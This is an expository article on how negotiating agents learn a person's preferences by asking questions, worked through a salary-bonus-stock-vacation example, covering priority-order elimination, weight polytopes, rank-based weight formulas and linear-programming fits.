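# Learning a negotiator's preferences by asking questions

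## Negotiating over several issues, and what the agent has to learn

Automated negotiation depends on preference elicitation, which means finding out what a person wants by asking. A program that bargains for or against someone, called an agent, can run through thousands of possible deals in a moment, but it cannot distinguish good deals from bad ones until it has learned how much each issue matters to the people involved. The agent can start with every set of priorities a person might have, ask questions, and discard the sets that the answers rule out.

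In *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) trace research on automated negotiators back to the early 1980s. They expect such agents to renew household energy contracts and to settle what connected devices may do with personal data, where bargaining by hand would be too slow and costly. People could also use help with deals that cover many issues. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people negotiated a property rental with an AI landlord over one, three, five and seven issues at a time. Without support, their results held steady up to three issues and dropped sharply beyond that.

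### Issues, levels and outcomes

Researchers usually study these negotiations as multi-issue bargaining. An issue is a matter the parties must settle, such as salary or vacation, and each issue has several possible levels. An outcome is a complete deal, with one level chosen for every issue. If the parties fail to agree, each gets a fallback, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), which is usually worth much less than a deal.

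A job negotiation from Johnson and Gratch (2020), in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, will serve as the example throughout. An employee and an employer must agree on salary, bonus, stock options and vacation days, each at a level from 1 to 10. Higher levels are better for the employee. Salary, for instance, runs from $70,000 at level 1 to $160,000 at level 10 in steps of $10,000. Four issues with ten levels each make 10,000 possible outcomes. Both sides score an outcome in points:

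| | Salary | Bonus | Stock | Vacation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee: points for each level obtained | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Employer: points for each level short of 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A salary of $90,000 is level 3, which gives the employee 15 points and the employer 35. Each side adds up its points over the four issues, and neither side sees the other's row of the table.

The employee's fallback is worth 6 points. Even level 1 on every issue yields 11, so any agreement beats walking away, which is unusual. In other settings, a negotiator should refuse offers worth less than the fallback. Trials of language-model agents use the same scoring scheme. In one negotiation over camping supplies in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a user gets two packages of firewood at 5 points each, two of food at 4 and one of water at 3. The deal is worth 21 points, compared with 5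 for no deal.

### Trading across issues

In the job example, whatever one side gains on salary or stock, the other loses. But both sides can gain by trading bonus against vacation. If they raise the bonus by one level and cut vacation by one level, each comes out 2 points ahead, because the employee gains 3 points on the bonus and loses 1 on vacation, while the employer loses 1 on the bonus and gains 3 on vacation.

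An outcome with level 5 on every issue gives each side 55 points and looks like a sensible compromise to someone who cannot see the other row. Four swaps of vacation for bonus bring both sides to 63. Trading one level of stock for one more level of bonus then brings both to 64, for a total of 128, the most that any outcome in this negotiation can yield.

Neither party can find these swaps from its own row alone. To see that vacation for bonus is a good exchange, the employee has to know that the employer cares more about vacation than about bonuses, and the employer has to know the reverse about the employee. But people often assume that the other side wants exactly what they want, an error psychologists call the fixed-pie bias. *Negotiating Agents* (Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues, 2012) quotes the negotiation researcher Leigh Thompson's estimate that fewer than 4 percent of managers reach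 mutually beneficial deals when tested.

Knowing the other side's priorities is one way to reach such deals. Johnson and Gratch point to another, the psychologist Dean Pruitt's trial-and-error heuristic. If both parties keep making offers that claim more of what they value most and concede what they value least, they can find good trades without understanding each other. An accurate picture of the other side's priorities also doesn't guarantee a good deal, since a negotiator may not know how to use it, or may face a counterpart who distrusts a generous-looking offer. Asking can be a direct way to find these trades, provided that the answers are good.

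### Weights and priority orders

The scoring rule in the job example is a case of additive utility, the usual assumption in this field. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, write it in its standard form. For an outcome with n issues,

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each v is the value to the person of the level obtained on that issue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of the issue. The weights are at least zero and sum to 1. Together, the weights and the level values make up the person's preference profile.

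The employee's points per level sum to 11, so dividing by 11 gives weights of 5/11 (about 0.45) for salary, 3/11 (0.27) for bonus, 2/11 (0.18) for stock and 1/11 (0.09) for vacation. If values rise in equal steps from 0 at level 1 to 1 at level 10, the employee's utility is 0.44 for the outcome with level 5 on every issue and 0.54 for the 64-point outcome. The new scale doesn't change the ranking of outcomes.

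Steps need not be equal. In Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's rental task, one issue is which utilities the rent includes, and its seven options are worth 5, 15, 30, 55, 80, 100 and 110 points to the tenant. An agent negotiating with this tenant would have to learn the values of the levels as well as the weights. In the job example the steps are equal, so the agent only has to learn the employee's four weights.

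A priority order contains less information than the weights, because it ranks the issues from most to least important without showing how much more one matters than another. The employee's order is salary, bonus, stock, vacation, and the employer's is salary, vacation, stock, bonus. These orders are enough to show that both sides gain if the employee gives up one level of vacation for one level of bonus, since the employee ranks bonus above vacation and the employer ranks vacation above bonus. But working out how many levels of vacation the employee would give up for one level of bonus requires the weights, which show that the employee breaks even at three.

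A priority order also leaves some choices between outcomes open. Suppose the employee can have either one more level of salary or one more level each of bonus and stock. With 5, 3, 2 and 1 points per level, the employee is indifferent. Someone with 8, 3, 2 and 1 would take the salary, and someone with 4, 3, 2 and 1 would take the bonus and stock, yet all three people have the same priority order. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) assumes weights based on rank, so that the top issue among four counts 4, the next 3, and so on down to 1, a rule known as the Borda score. The agent then doesn't have to ask about amounts, but it would wrongly predict that the indifferent employee prefers the bonus and stock.

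The additive formula assumes that the rate at which someone would trade one issue for another does not depend on the level of a third. This assumption can fail. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual, gives the example of restaurant diners, most of whom can choose a main dish without looking at the wine list but cannot choose the wine without knowing the dish. In the job negotiation, extra vacation might mean little to an employee whose salary is too low to pay for a trip. Researchers have built richer models for such cases. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), for example, generalises the additive formula to issues that depend on each other. These models have more quantities to learn, so the agent has to ask more questions.

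### Whom the agent asks

If the agent works for the employee, it questions its own user, who has good reason to answer truthfully because the agent will bargain for the preferences it learns. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for instance, the language model Claude interviewed 69 employees before trading their belongings for them. Even honest answers take effort to give and can be unreliable. Baarslag and colleagues note that users are often unwilling or unable to engage with a negotiation system at length, and they recommend that agents choose the most informative question and ask it when it matters, including during a negotiation. A deeper problem, raised by Jonker and colleagues, is that people facing a new kind of decision have no stable preferences and construct them when asked. The wording of the question and the alternatives shown can then influence the answer.

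Now suppose the agent bargains for the employer, as the computer did in Johnson and Gratch's study. It still has to learn the same four weights, but the employee is now its counterpart and may lose points by answering frankly. Negotiators generally keep their preferences to themselves for fear of exploitation, as Jonker and colleagues observe, and some lie about them. Gratch and colleagues found that when every issue has the same number of levels, and under their rule of treating ranks as weights, the best lie is to claim the same priorities as the other side.

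The job example shows why this works, this time with the employer lying. Suppose the employer claims to value each level of bonus at 3 points and each level of vacation at 1, just as the employee does. An extra level of bonus then seems to be worth three levels of vacation to both of them, so the employee agrees to give up the vacation for the bonus. The employee gains 3 points and loses 3. By its true weights, the employer loses 1 point and gains 9. The trade creates 8 points of value, all of which go to the employer, but the employee believes that both sides came out even.

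But a counterpart who reveals nothing also misses out on the trades. Mell and Gratch (2017), in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, describe this problem using two terms from the psychologist Harold Kelley, the dilemma of honesty (how much to disclose) and the dilemma of trust (how much to believe). Gratch and colleagues assume that ordinary negotiators resolve it by reciprocity, giving honest information if they get comparable information back. If so, a counterpart's answers are evidence, though weaker evidence than a user's.

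An agent can also learn preferences from a person's offers instead of asking questions. An employee who keeps conceding vacation but holds out for salary suggests that salary matters more to them. But a negotiation typically takes only 5 to 30 moves, according to Jonker and colleagues, and a single offer reveals little because it reflects both what the person wants and what they think the other side will accept. A direct question can isolate one pair of issues.

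### What the agent can ask

Queries differ in how much effort they take to answer and how much the agent can learn from them. The table gives examples of questions an agent could ask the employee, and what a truthful answer to each would establish.

| Kind of query | Example | What the answer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two issues | Does a level of bonus matter more to you than a level of vacation? | Bonus has the larger weight |
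| Name the most important issue | Which of the four matters most? | Salary has a larger weight than each of the others |
| Compare two outcomes | From level 5 on everything, would you rather go up two levels in salary or three in bonus? | The salary weight is more than one and a half times the bonus weight |
| Test an outcome against a threshold | Is the top salary, with the lowest level of all else, at least halfway from the worst deal to the best? | The salary weight is below one half |
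| State a number | Out of 100 points of importance, how many go to salary? | The salary weight is about 0.45 |

IAGO, the online platform on which Mell and Gratch and later Johnson and Gratch ran their agents, lets people compare only issues. A player can say or ask whether one item is worth more than another, less, or the same, and whether an item is worth the most or the least. Baarslag and colleagues propose questions about whole outcomes, which the agent could ask as offers come in.

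People are far better at ranking than at quantifying, as Gratch and colleagues remark. This is a problem for the last kind of query in the table, even though, judging by the table, four such questions, or three and a subtraction, would be enough to learn the person's preferences. The British civil service's Government Analysis Function (2024) gives analysts similar advice in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*. It says that when people rate the strength of their preferences directly, their answers have limited repeatability, whereas their rankings tend to be the same each time.

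A number is also hard to give because the question is incomplete. A weight measures how much the whole range of levels on an issue matters, and "how important is salary to you?" does not mention a range. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a car buyer who thinks of price as very important but has a shortlist of five cars that differ by only £200. Price should get a low weight in that choice, and a higher one if the gap were £2,000. Similarly, if the ten salary levels in the job negotiation were $1,000 apart instead of $10,000, and the employee valued each dollar as before, a level of salary would be worth half a point. The weight of salary would fall from 0.45 to about 0.08, below even vacation, though the employee might still sincerely say that salary matters most.

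Decision analysts handle this with a procedure called swing weighting. They ask the person to imagine an outcome with every issue at its worst level and say which issue they would most like to move to its best. The employee would pick salary, since going from level 1 to level 10 on salary is worth 45 points, compared with 27 for bonus, 18 for stock and 9 for vacation. The analysts give salary a rating of 100, and the employee rates the swing from worst to best on each other issue relative to that. A perfectly consistent employee would answer 60, 40 and 20, and dividing each of the four ratings by their total, 220, recovers the weights exactly.

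Real people are less exact, and they still have to give numbers for the later ratings, but in the first step they only decide which of two swings matters more. An agent can elicit preferences using only such comparisons if it asks several of them, and the simplest version finds only the priority order.

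## Keeping a list of priority orders and striking out those an answer rules out

The simplest way for an agent to learn a priority order is to list every order the person could have and cross out those that conflict with what the person says. Mell and Gratch, in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, call their version the Consistency Algorithm, and all four of the agents they built to negotiate with people on IAGO use it. The algorithm takes in statements that use any of IAGO's five relations (more, less, the same, most and least), and it treats an answer and a volunteered remark alike. It runs again after every new statement:

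1. List every possible priority order.
2. Put the new statement at the end of a queue, and delete every order that contradicts any statement in the queue.
3. If no order is left, set aside the oldest statement and check whether any order fits the others. If none does, put it back and try the next oldest.
4. As soon as setting aside a statement helps, drop that statement for good and tell the person which one it was.
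5. If only dropping the newest statement would help, erase the whole queue and tell the person.

The full list of priority orders is the hypothesis space. The orders that the negotiator's answers have not ruled out make up the version space, a term from machine learning.

### How far each answer shortens the list

In the job negotiation, suppose the agent bargains for the employer and is trying to learn the employee's priority order. Any of the four issues can come first, any of the other three second, and either remaining issue third, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. For n issues, there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders.

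If the agent asks whether salary matters more than bonus, 12 of the 24 orders remain whether the employee says yes or no, because each order with salary ahead of bonus can be paired with one that differs only in having the two swapped. Asking whether salary is most important divides the list less evenly. A yes leaves the 6 orders that start with salary, and a no leaves the other 18.

Asking "Which issue matters most?" always leaves 6 orders, because the question has four possible answers and each fits a quarter of the list. Mell and Gratch's agents ask it when a player remarks that both sides should be happy with the agreement. The employee would answer "salary". Asking which of the remaining three issues matters most would leave 2 orders, and a third question, comparing the last two issues, would decide between them.

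The agent needs more questions if they are yes/no questions. Each question splits the list in two, and the larger part holds at least half of the orders. If the employee's order is always in the larger part, a list of 24 shrinks at best to 12, 6, 3, 2 and then 1, which takes five questions. With n issues, the agent can tell all n! orders apart only if each has its own series of answers, and k yes/no answers can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways. So 2ᵏ must be at least n!, and k must be at least log₂(n!), the number of halvings that would reduce the list to one order. For four issues, log₂(24) is about 4.6, which rounds up to five questions.

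Five comparisons are also enough. The agent can compare salary with bonus (12 orders left) and stock with vacation (6 left), and then compare the two winners. The employee puts salary ahead of stock, which leaves three orders, all starting with salary. The fourth question compares bonus with stock, and only one order is left because the employee prefers bonus. If the employee preferred stock to bonus, the agent would need a fifth question, comparing bonus with vacation.

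| Issues | Possible orders (n!) | Fewest yes/no questions that could always suffice | Pairs of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 13 | 21 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 16 | 28 |

The last column gives the number of questions an agent would ask if it compared every issue with every other. With eight issues that is 28 questions, which an agent could cut to 16 by choosing them well. The list of orders grows much faster than the number of questions, but IAGO games normally have no more than five issues, which gives at most 120 orders to check.

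### When statements contradict each other

An agent that asks only what it cannot already infer will never strike out every order, because each possible answer leaves at least one, so it will never detect a wrong answer. Contradictions appear only when a person addresses something that earlier statements have settled. People may do this when they volunteer remarks, and Mell and Gratch's agents sometimes prompt it by asking a player to confirm which item is the favorite.

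Suppose the employee makes four statements, and the last is a slip:

| Statement | Orders left |
|---|---|
| Vacation matters least | 6 |
| Salary matters more than bonus | 3 |
| Bonus matters more than stock | 1 |
| Stock matters more than salary | 0 |

The agent first sets aside the statement about vacation, but the other three still form a circle, so no order fits them. It puts that statement back and sets aside the second one, "salary matters more than bonus." Only one order then fits: bonus, stock, salary, vacation. The agent tells the employee which statement it dropped and continues with this order.

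The agent has thrown out a true statement and kept the false one. If the employee repeats the lost statement, the statements form a circle again, and the agent drops "bonus matters more than stock", which is now the oldest. The employee has to repeat that one too before the false statement becomes the oldest and is dropped. Contradicting the false statement directly works better. If the employee responds to the first repair with "salary matters more than stock", the agent has to drop the false statement at once, because no other deletion removes the contradiction.

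Trusting recent statements over old ones makes sense for people who change their minds or work out what they want as they talk. It works badly for someone who misreads a question late in the conversation, and the algorithm's last step can make the damage worse. Suppose the employee has said that salary matters more than bonus and that salary matters more than stock, and then mistakenly picks "least" instead of "most" from the menu when describing salary. Dropping either older statement leaves the other in conflict with the new one, so the agent erases all three and goes back to 24 orders, although deleting the mistaken answer alone would have been enough.

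A natural alternative is to discard as few statements as possible. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, studied this problem for groups whose members disagree, such as business travelers who want a new airport near the city center and residents who want it far away. They proved that finding the smallest set of preferences to discard is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With four issues, however, the agent can count how many statements each of the 24 orders contradicts and keep the orders with the lowest count. For the menu mistake, this rule discards only the wrong click. For the four statements in the table, three orders contradict one statement each, and the true order is among them. The agent still cannot tell which statement was wrong, but it can tell that it should ask again.

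Johnson and Gratch replaced the list with a running tally in their version of the agent. An issue gains a point for each positive statement about it and loses one for each negative statement, and the agent ranks the issues by their totals. A tally can never run empty. But it gives weight to whatever a person happens to talk about. If the employee says once that salary matters more than bonus, and three times that bonus matters more than something else, bonus ends up ahead of salary, even though the employee has said the opposite and has never contradicted it. The list would keep salary ahead. (An agent can also keep all the orders and adjust their probabilities, so that one wrong answer does less harm.)

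None of these repairs detects a consistent lie. Mell and Gratch's agents assume that people tell the truth, so they will accept an employee's false claim to care most about vacation if the employee sticks to it.

### Making offers before the list is down to one order

An agent often has to make an offer while several orders are still possible. Mell and Gratch's agents make a counteroffer whenever they reject a proposal, and an offer whenever the player asks for one. They choose which order to assume using what Mell and Gratch call the Minimax Preference Algorithm. The agent picks the remaining order that would be worth the most points to itself, and treats it as true until a new statement changes the list. It then proposes deals that give each side one more item of its favorite kind.

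The agent also uses this guess to decide which proposals to accept. It must gain something itself, and the player's estimated gain can exceed its own only if the difference is less than the number of issues. With four issues, for example, it would accept 7 points for itself and 10 for the player. It applies this test both to the new proposal and to everything agreed so far. Because the test relies on the guess, a mistake about the player's priorities can lead the agent to reject a fair deal or accept a lopsided one.

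This algorithm assumes the best case, although "minimax" in decision theory usually refers to limiting the damage in the worst case. Mell and Gratch themselves describe the algorithm as optimistic. An agent working for the employer would start by assuming that the employee's order is bonus, stock, vacation, salary, the exact reverse of the employer's.

The alternative is to average over the surviving orders. To compare the two, suppose the employee has said that salary matters most and that stock matters more than vacation. Three orders survive, differing only in where they place bonus. Suppose also that the agent assigns the issues 5, 3, 2 and 1 points per level by rank, that the current terms are at level 5 on every issue, and that the employee will sign only for at least 6 more points. The agent wants the smallest concession that meets this requirement.

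Under the optimistic assumption, bonus comes second and each level is worth 3 points to the employee, so two levels are enough. Averaged over the three orders, a level of bonus is worth only 2 points, so the agent would offer three levels. A cautious agent would look for a concession that works under all three orders, and the one that gives up the least is one level of bonus plus two levels of stock.

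| Concession | Cost to the employer | Employee's gain if bonus is second | If bonus is third | If bonus is last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of bonus (optimistic) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Three levels of bonus (average) | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| One level of bonus, two of stock (cautious) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

If the three orders are equally likely, the employee accepts the optimistic offer one time in three, the average-based offer two times in three, and the cautious one always. The best choice depends on how many points the employer loses when an offer is refused. If that number is L, the expected loss is (2 + 2L)/3 for the optimistic offer, (6 + L)/3 for the average-based one and 5 for the cautious one. The optimistic offer is best if L is below 4, the average-based one if L is between 4 and 9, and the cautious one if L is above 9. A refusal that only takes up a minute of a ten-minute game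 may well lose the employer less than 4 points, and the agent learns something from it. If a refusal ends the talks, the employer loses far more than 9, since a good deal in this negotiation is worth about 64 points to each side.

The optimistic guess is correct for the employee in the job example, whose second priority is bonus. The game that 196 people played against Mell and Gratch's agents favored this guess even more. The two sides divided gold, iron, bananas and spices, and the person's priorities were the exact reverse of the agent's, so an optimistic agent had the right order from the start. The game therefore could not show how well optimistic guessing works with people whose priorities overlap with the agent's.

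Published accounts of the rule also disagree. Johnson and Gratch write that Pinocchio, one of the same four agents and the default on IAGO, assumes that the person shares its own priorities until told otherwise. This assumption, the fixed-pie bias, was built in to imitate an inexperienced negotiator and is the opposite of the optimistic rule. An employer's agent of this kind would have no reason to swap vacation for bonus until the employee stated different priorities, while an optimistic one would propose the swap right away. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes another pessimistic agent, Agent Murphy, which tended to assume the worst about people's preferences. The contest it entered could not isolate the effect of that assumption, because the agents also differed in how they made offers and talked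 to people.

### Preferences that are not on the list

Equality, one of the five relations, is incompatible with every order on the list. Suppose an employee truthfully says that bonus and stock matter equally. Each of the 24 orders puts one above the other, so the statement rules them all out. Dropping older statements doesn't remove the contradiction, so the algorithm as Mell and Gratch describe it would erase everything the employee has said. Players in their game had no reason to make such a statement, since the four items were worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to them.

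The remedy is to add orders with ties to the list. Besides the 24 orders without ties, there are 36 with one tied pair, 6 with two tied pairs, 8 in which three issues tie, and 1 in which all four tie. That makes 75 orders, so an agent would need at least seven yes/no questions, instead of five, to tell them apart.

The same difficulty came up earlier in machine learning. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces for programs that learn a rule from examples. His candidate elimination algorithm stores only the most general and most specific rules that fit the examples so far, because any rule between them also fits. An agent can similarly save space by storing comparisons between pairs of issues instead of whole orders. Twenty issues have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders but only 190 pairs.

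*Learning opponent's preferences for effective negotiation* (Aydoğan and Yolum, 2010) applies candidate elimination to negotiation. A wine seller's agent uses offers, rather than direct questions, to learn what a customer will accept. It treats wines the customer requests as examples of what the customer likes, and wines the customer turns down as examples of what to avoid.

In one example, a customer requests a dry French red and then refuses a sweet French rosé. The most general rules that fit are "any red wine" and "any dry wine". The customer next requests an off-dry Italian white, which fits neither, so no general rule is left. The customer may still be consistent, for instance if they like all reds and also off-dry whites. The original algorithm can't represent that rule because it can only join conditions with "and", and the rule contains an "or".

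Aydoğan and Yolum's revised algorithm keeps a record of the refused wines. When a request fits none of the general rules, the algorithm adds a rule that covers the request and still excludes every refused wine. In their experiments, sellers using this algorithm reached agreements faster and more often than sellers using several other learning methods. The algorithm enlarges the list when it is empty, whereas Mell and Gratch's agents discard something the person said. An agent can't tell from an empty list alone whether the person made a mistake, which would make discarding right, or the list was too short to begin with, which would make enlarging it right.

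Choosing which rules or orders to include in a version space means making an assumption about the other side, as the wine example shows. Aydoğan (2010) therefore goes too far in *Preferences and Learning in Multi-Agent Negotiation* when she argues that version spaces suit negotiation because they require no assumptions about how the other side represents its preferences.

Even with ties on the list, the agent doesn't learn how much more one issue matters than another. Once the only order left is salary, bonus, stock, vacation, the weight of salary could be anything from just over a quarter, with all four issues nearly equal, to just under 1. More comparisons of two issues cannot narrow this range, because the order already determines every answer. To narrow it, the agent has to ask about amounts.

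## From orders to weights: each answer as a cut through the space of weights

To learn how much each issue matters, an agent has to search among weights instead of orders. It can't list every set of weights, because there are infinitely many, but it can treat each set as a point in a geometric figure and use the person's answers to cut pieces off that figure.

### Weights as points

If we leave vacation out of the negotiation for now, the employee's 5, 3 and 2 points per level become weights of 0.5 for salary, 0.3 for bonus and 0.2 for stock. All possible sets of three weights fill a triangle. At each corner one issue has all the weight, and at the center each has a third. The employee's weights are a point inside the triangle, closer to the salary corner than to the other two.

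Salary and bonus have equal weights along the line from the stock corner to the middle of the opposite side. If the employee says salary matters more than bonus, only the half of the triangle on the salary side of this line remains. The other two pairs have similar lines, and the three lines divide the triangle into six pieces of equal size, one for each priority order.

With four issues, the figure is a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, and the 24 priority orders divide it into 24 equal pieces. Mathematicians call the triangle, the tetrahedron and their counterparts in higher dimensions simplexes. The simplex is the hypothesis space for weights. An employee's full priority order narrows that space to one piece, about 4 percent of the whole, but the piece still stretches from the center of the tetrahedron to the salary corner.

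### From an answer to an inequality

The priority order therefore leaves many trades undecided, such as one more level of salary against one more level each of bonus and vacation. The employee prefers the salary, which is worth 5 points against 4 for the bonus and vacation together. Someone with the same priority order but weights of 7, 6, 3 and 2 points per level prefers the bonus and vacation.

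If the agent asks about this trade, it can turn the answer into a condition on the weights. Let s, b, t and v be the weights of salary, bonus, stock and vacation. With ten evenly spaced levels, each extra level adds one ninth of the issue's weight. Starting from level 5 on everything, outcome A raises salary to level 6, and outcome B raises bonus and vacation to level 6. Everything else cancels out in the difference between the two utilities:

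U(A) − U(B) = (s − b − v)/9

The employee prefers A, so s must be greater than b + v. The points where s equals b + v form a plane through the tetrahedron, and the answer removes everything on the side where s is less than b + v.

With additive utility and known level values, every comparison of two outcomes makes a straight cut like this. Toffano and Wilson (2022), in *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*, describe the region left after several answers as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. This region is the version space for weights.

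The trade above does not set an upper limit on salary's weight. To find one, the agent can ask the employee to choose between the top salary with level 1 on everything else, and the lowest salary with level 10 on everything else. The employee prefers the second package, by 65 points to 56, so salary must weigh less than the other three issues combined, and so less than one half.

| What the agent knows | Share of the simplex left | Salary | Bonus | Stock | Vacation |
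|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| The priority order | 1/24 | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Also: salary beats bonus plus vacation | 1/30 | 0.33 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Also: the other three together beat salary | 1/80 | 0.33 to 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.2 |

The two answers are not equally useful. The first removes only a fifth of what the order had left, and the second removes five eighths of the rest. (Choosing good cuts is a problem of its own.)

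If the employee says that two outcomes are equally good, the agent learns even more, because only the points on the plane remain. This employee is indifferent between one level of salary and one level each of bonus and stock, between one level of bonus and one level each of stock and vacation, and between one level of stock and two of vacation. These three ties determine the weights exactly. But people may call two outcomes equal when they are only close in value. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a margin of error, so that a tie leaves a thin slab instead of a plane.

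Without such a margin, one wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights, however many correct answers follow. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) set out the cutting procedure step by step and explicitly assume that the person has one true utility function and makes no errors in answering.

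### Choosing one set of weights to act on

To score offers, an agent usually needs a single set of weights. A natural choice is the center of whatever is left. When the agent knows only the priority order, what is left is a small tetrahedron whose center is the average of its four corners:

- salary has all the weight: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- salary and bonus share it: (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0)
- salary, bonus and stock share it: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0)
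- all four share it: (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

The average for salary is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or about 0.521. Decision analysts call the four averages rank-order centroid weights. Other formulas turn ranks into weights. The rank-sum formula gives the four ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, as the Borda rule does, and divides each by their total, 10. The sum-reciprocal formula takes 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the four ranks, adds 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively, and divides each sum by the total of all four sums.

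| | Salary | Bonus | Stock | Vacation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.455 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Rank sum | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.436 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.109 |
| Center after the two further answers | 0.447 | 0.307 | 0.182 | 0.064 |

The centroid gives salary too much weight and stock and vacation too little. The sum-reciprocal weights are almost exactly right for this employee, but one example is weak evidence about which formula is best in general.

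Research on that question first favored the centroid. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compared three formulas and found that the centroid identified the best option most accurately. But the centroid is the right average only if every point in the simplex is equally likely, and simulations often build in that assumption. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, varied that assumption. They simulated choices among six options with six criteria and counted how often each formula picked the same option as the true weights. When they drew the true weights evenly from the simplex, the centroid was right 84.8 percent of the time and rank sum 79.8 percent. When they drew a separate rating for each criterion and rescaled the ratings to sum to 1, which produces less extreme weights, the centroid fell to 79.9 percent and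 rank sum rose to 87.2. Sum reciprocal did well both times, with 83.0 and 84.9 percent.

Real weights seem to be less extreme than weights drawn uniformly at random. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited from people. Sum reciprocal came closest on average, and the centroid did relatively poorly. An agent that knows only the order should therefore prefer sum reciprocal.

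Unlike a formula based on ranks, the center of the polytope can reflect answers about amounts, because it moves with every cut. After the two further answers, this center is about half as far from the employee's true weights as the centroid was. A computer can approximate it by drawing many random sets of weights and averaging those that fit the answers.

### Fitting weights by linear programming

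Another way to pick a set of weights is linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best values of unknowns when the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. Srinivasan and Shocker's *Estimating the Weights for Multiple Attributes in a Composite Criterion* (1973) used it to find the weights that best fit an expert's comparisons of pairs of cases. One early application was a combined measure of managerial success.

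To allow for answers that don't fit together, the agent can add a slack variable z to each comparison:

U(preferred outcome) − U(other outcome) + z ≥ 0, with z ≥ 0

If some weights satisfy the comparison, z can be zero. Otherwise z is the amount by which the comparison fails. The program finds weights that minimize the sum of all the slacks, and computers can solve such programs quickly even with many issues.

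In this form, ties can satisfy contradictory statements. In the earlier example, the employee says in a circle that salary matters more than bonus, bonus more than stock, and stock more than salary. Equal weights satisfy all three inequalities with no slack. The UTA method, which dates from 1982, avoids this by requiring the preferred outcome to win by a small margin. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) gives its linear program in full. If each statement in the circle must hold by a margin e, the weights cancel when the three inequalities are added, and the total slack is at least 3e. This reveals the contradiction, but the program still can't identify the false statement, because the total is the same whether it puts all the slack on any one of the three or divides it equally.

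UTA also estimates the values of the levels. Its unknowns are the points that each level contributes to the total, so each unknown combines a weight and a level value. When no set of numbers fits a person's ranking, Greco and colleagues suggest allowing more flexible level values, asking the person to revise the ranking, or accepting a function that nearly fits. The first two correspond to an agent's options when its list of orders is empty, which are to enlarge the list or discard a statement.

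#### IBM's method for ranking bids

Corporate buyers may face hundreds of bids with dozens of attributes, and they often know which of two bids they prefer but find it hard to state weights. Bichler, Lee and colleagues (2001) developed WORA for these buyers at IBM and describe it in *Design and Implementation of an Intelligent Decision Analysis System for E-Sourcing*. The buyer ranks a few bids, and the software checks the rankings for circular preferences and for cases where the buyer prefers a bid that is no better on any attribute and worse on some. It then runs a linear program with constraints but nothing to maximize or minimize, and accepts any weights that satisfy the constraints.

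Guo, Müller and Weinhardt (2003), in *Elicitation of User Preferences for Multi-attribute Negotiation*, object that many different weights usually fit the answers. In the simulations by Bichler and colleagues, however, the remaining region of weights was mostly so small that adding a goal made little difference. They generated 70 random bids, revealed a simulated buyer's ranking one comparison at a time, and averaged the results over 40 runs. The estimated ranking of all bids reached a correlation of 0.9 with the true ranking after slightly more comparisons than there were attributes, and the number of bids hardly affected this.

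#### An agent that negotiates on estimated preferences

Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, brought linear programming to agents that bargain for a user. Their agent receives a ranking of some outcomes and works as follows:

1. Split the ranking into comparisons between neighbors, so that d ranked outcomes give d − 1 comparisons.
2. Treat the contribution of every level of every issue as an unknown that is at least zero.
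3. Write each comparison as an inequality with a slack variable.
4. Set the utility of the user's best outcome, which the agent must also know, to 1. Otherwise the program could satisfy every inequality by setting all the unknowns to zero.
5. Find the values with the smallest total slack, and negotiate with the resulting utility function.

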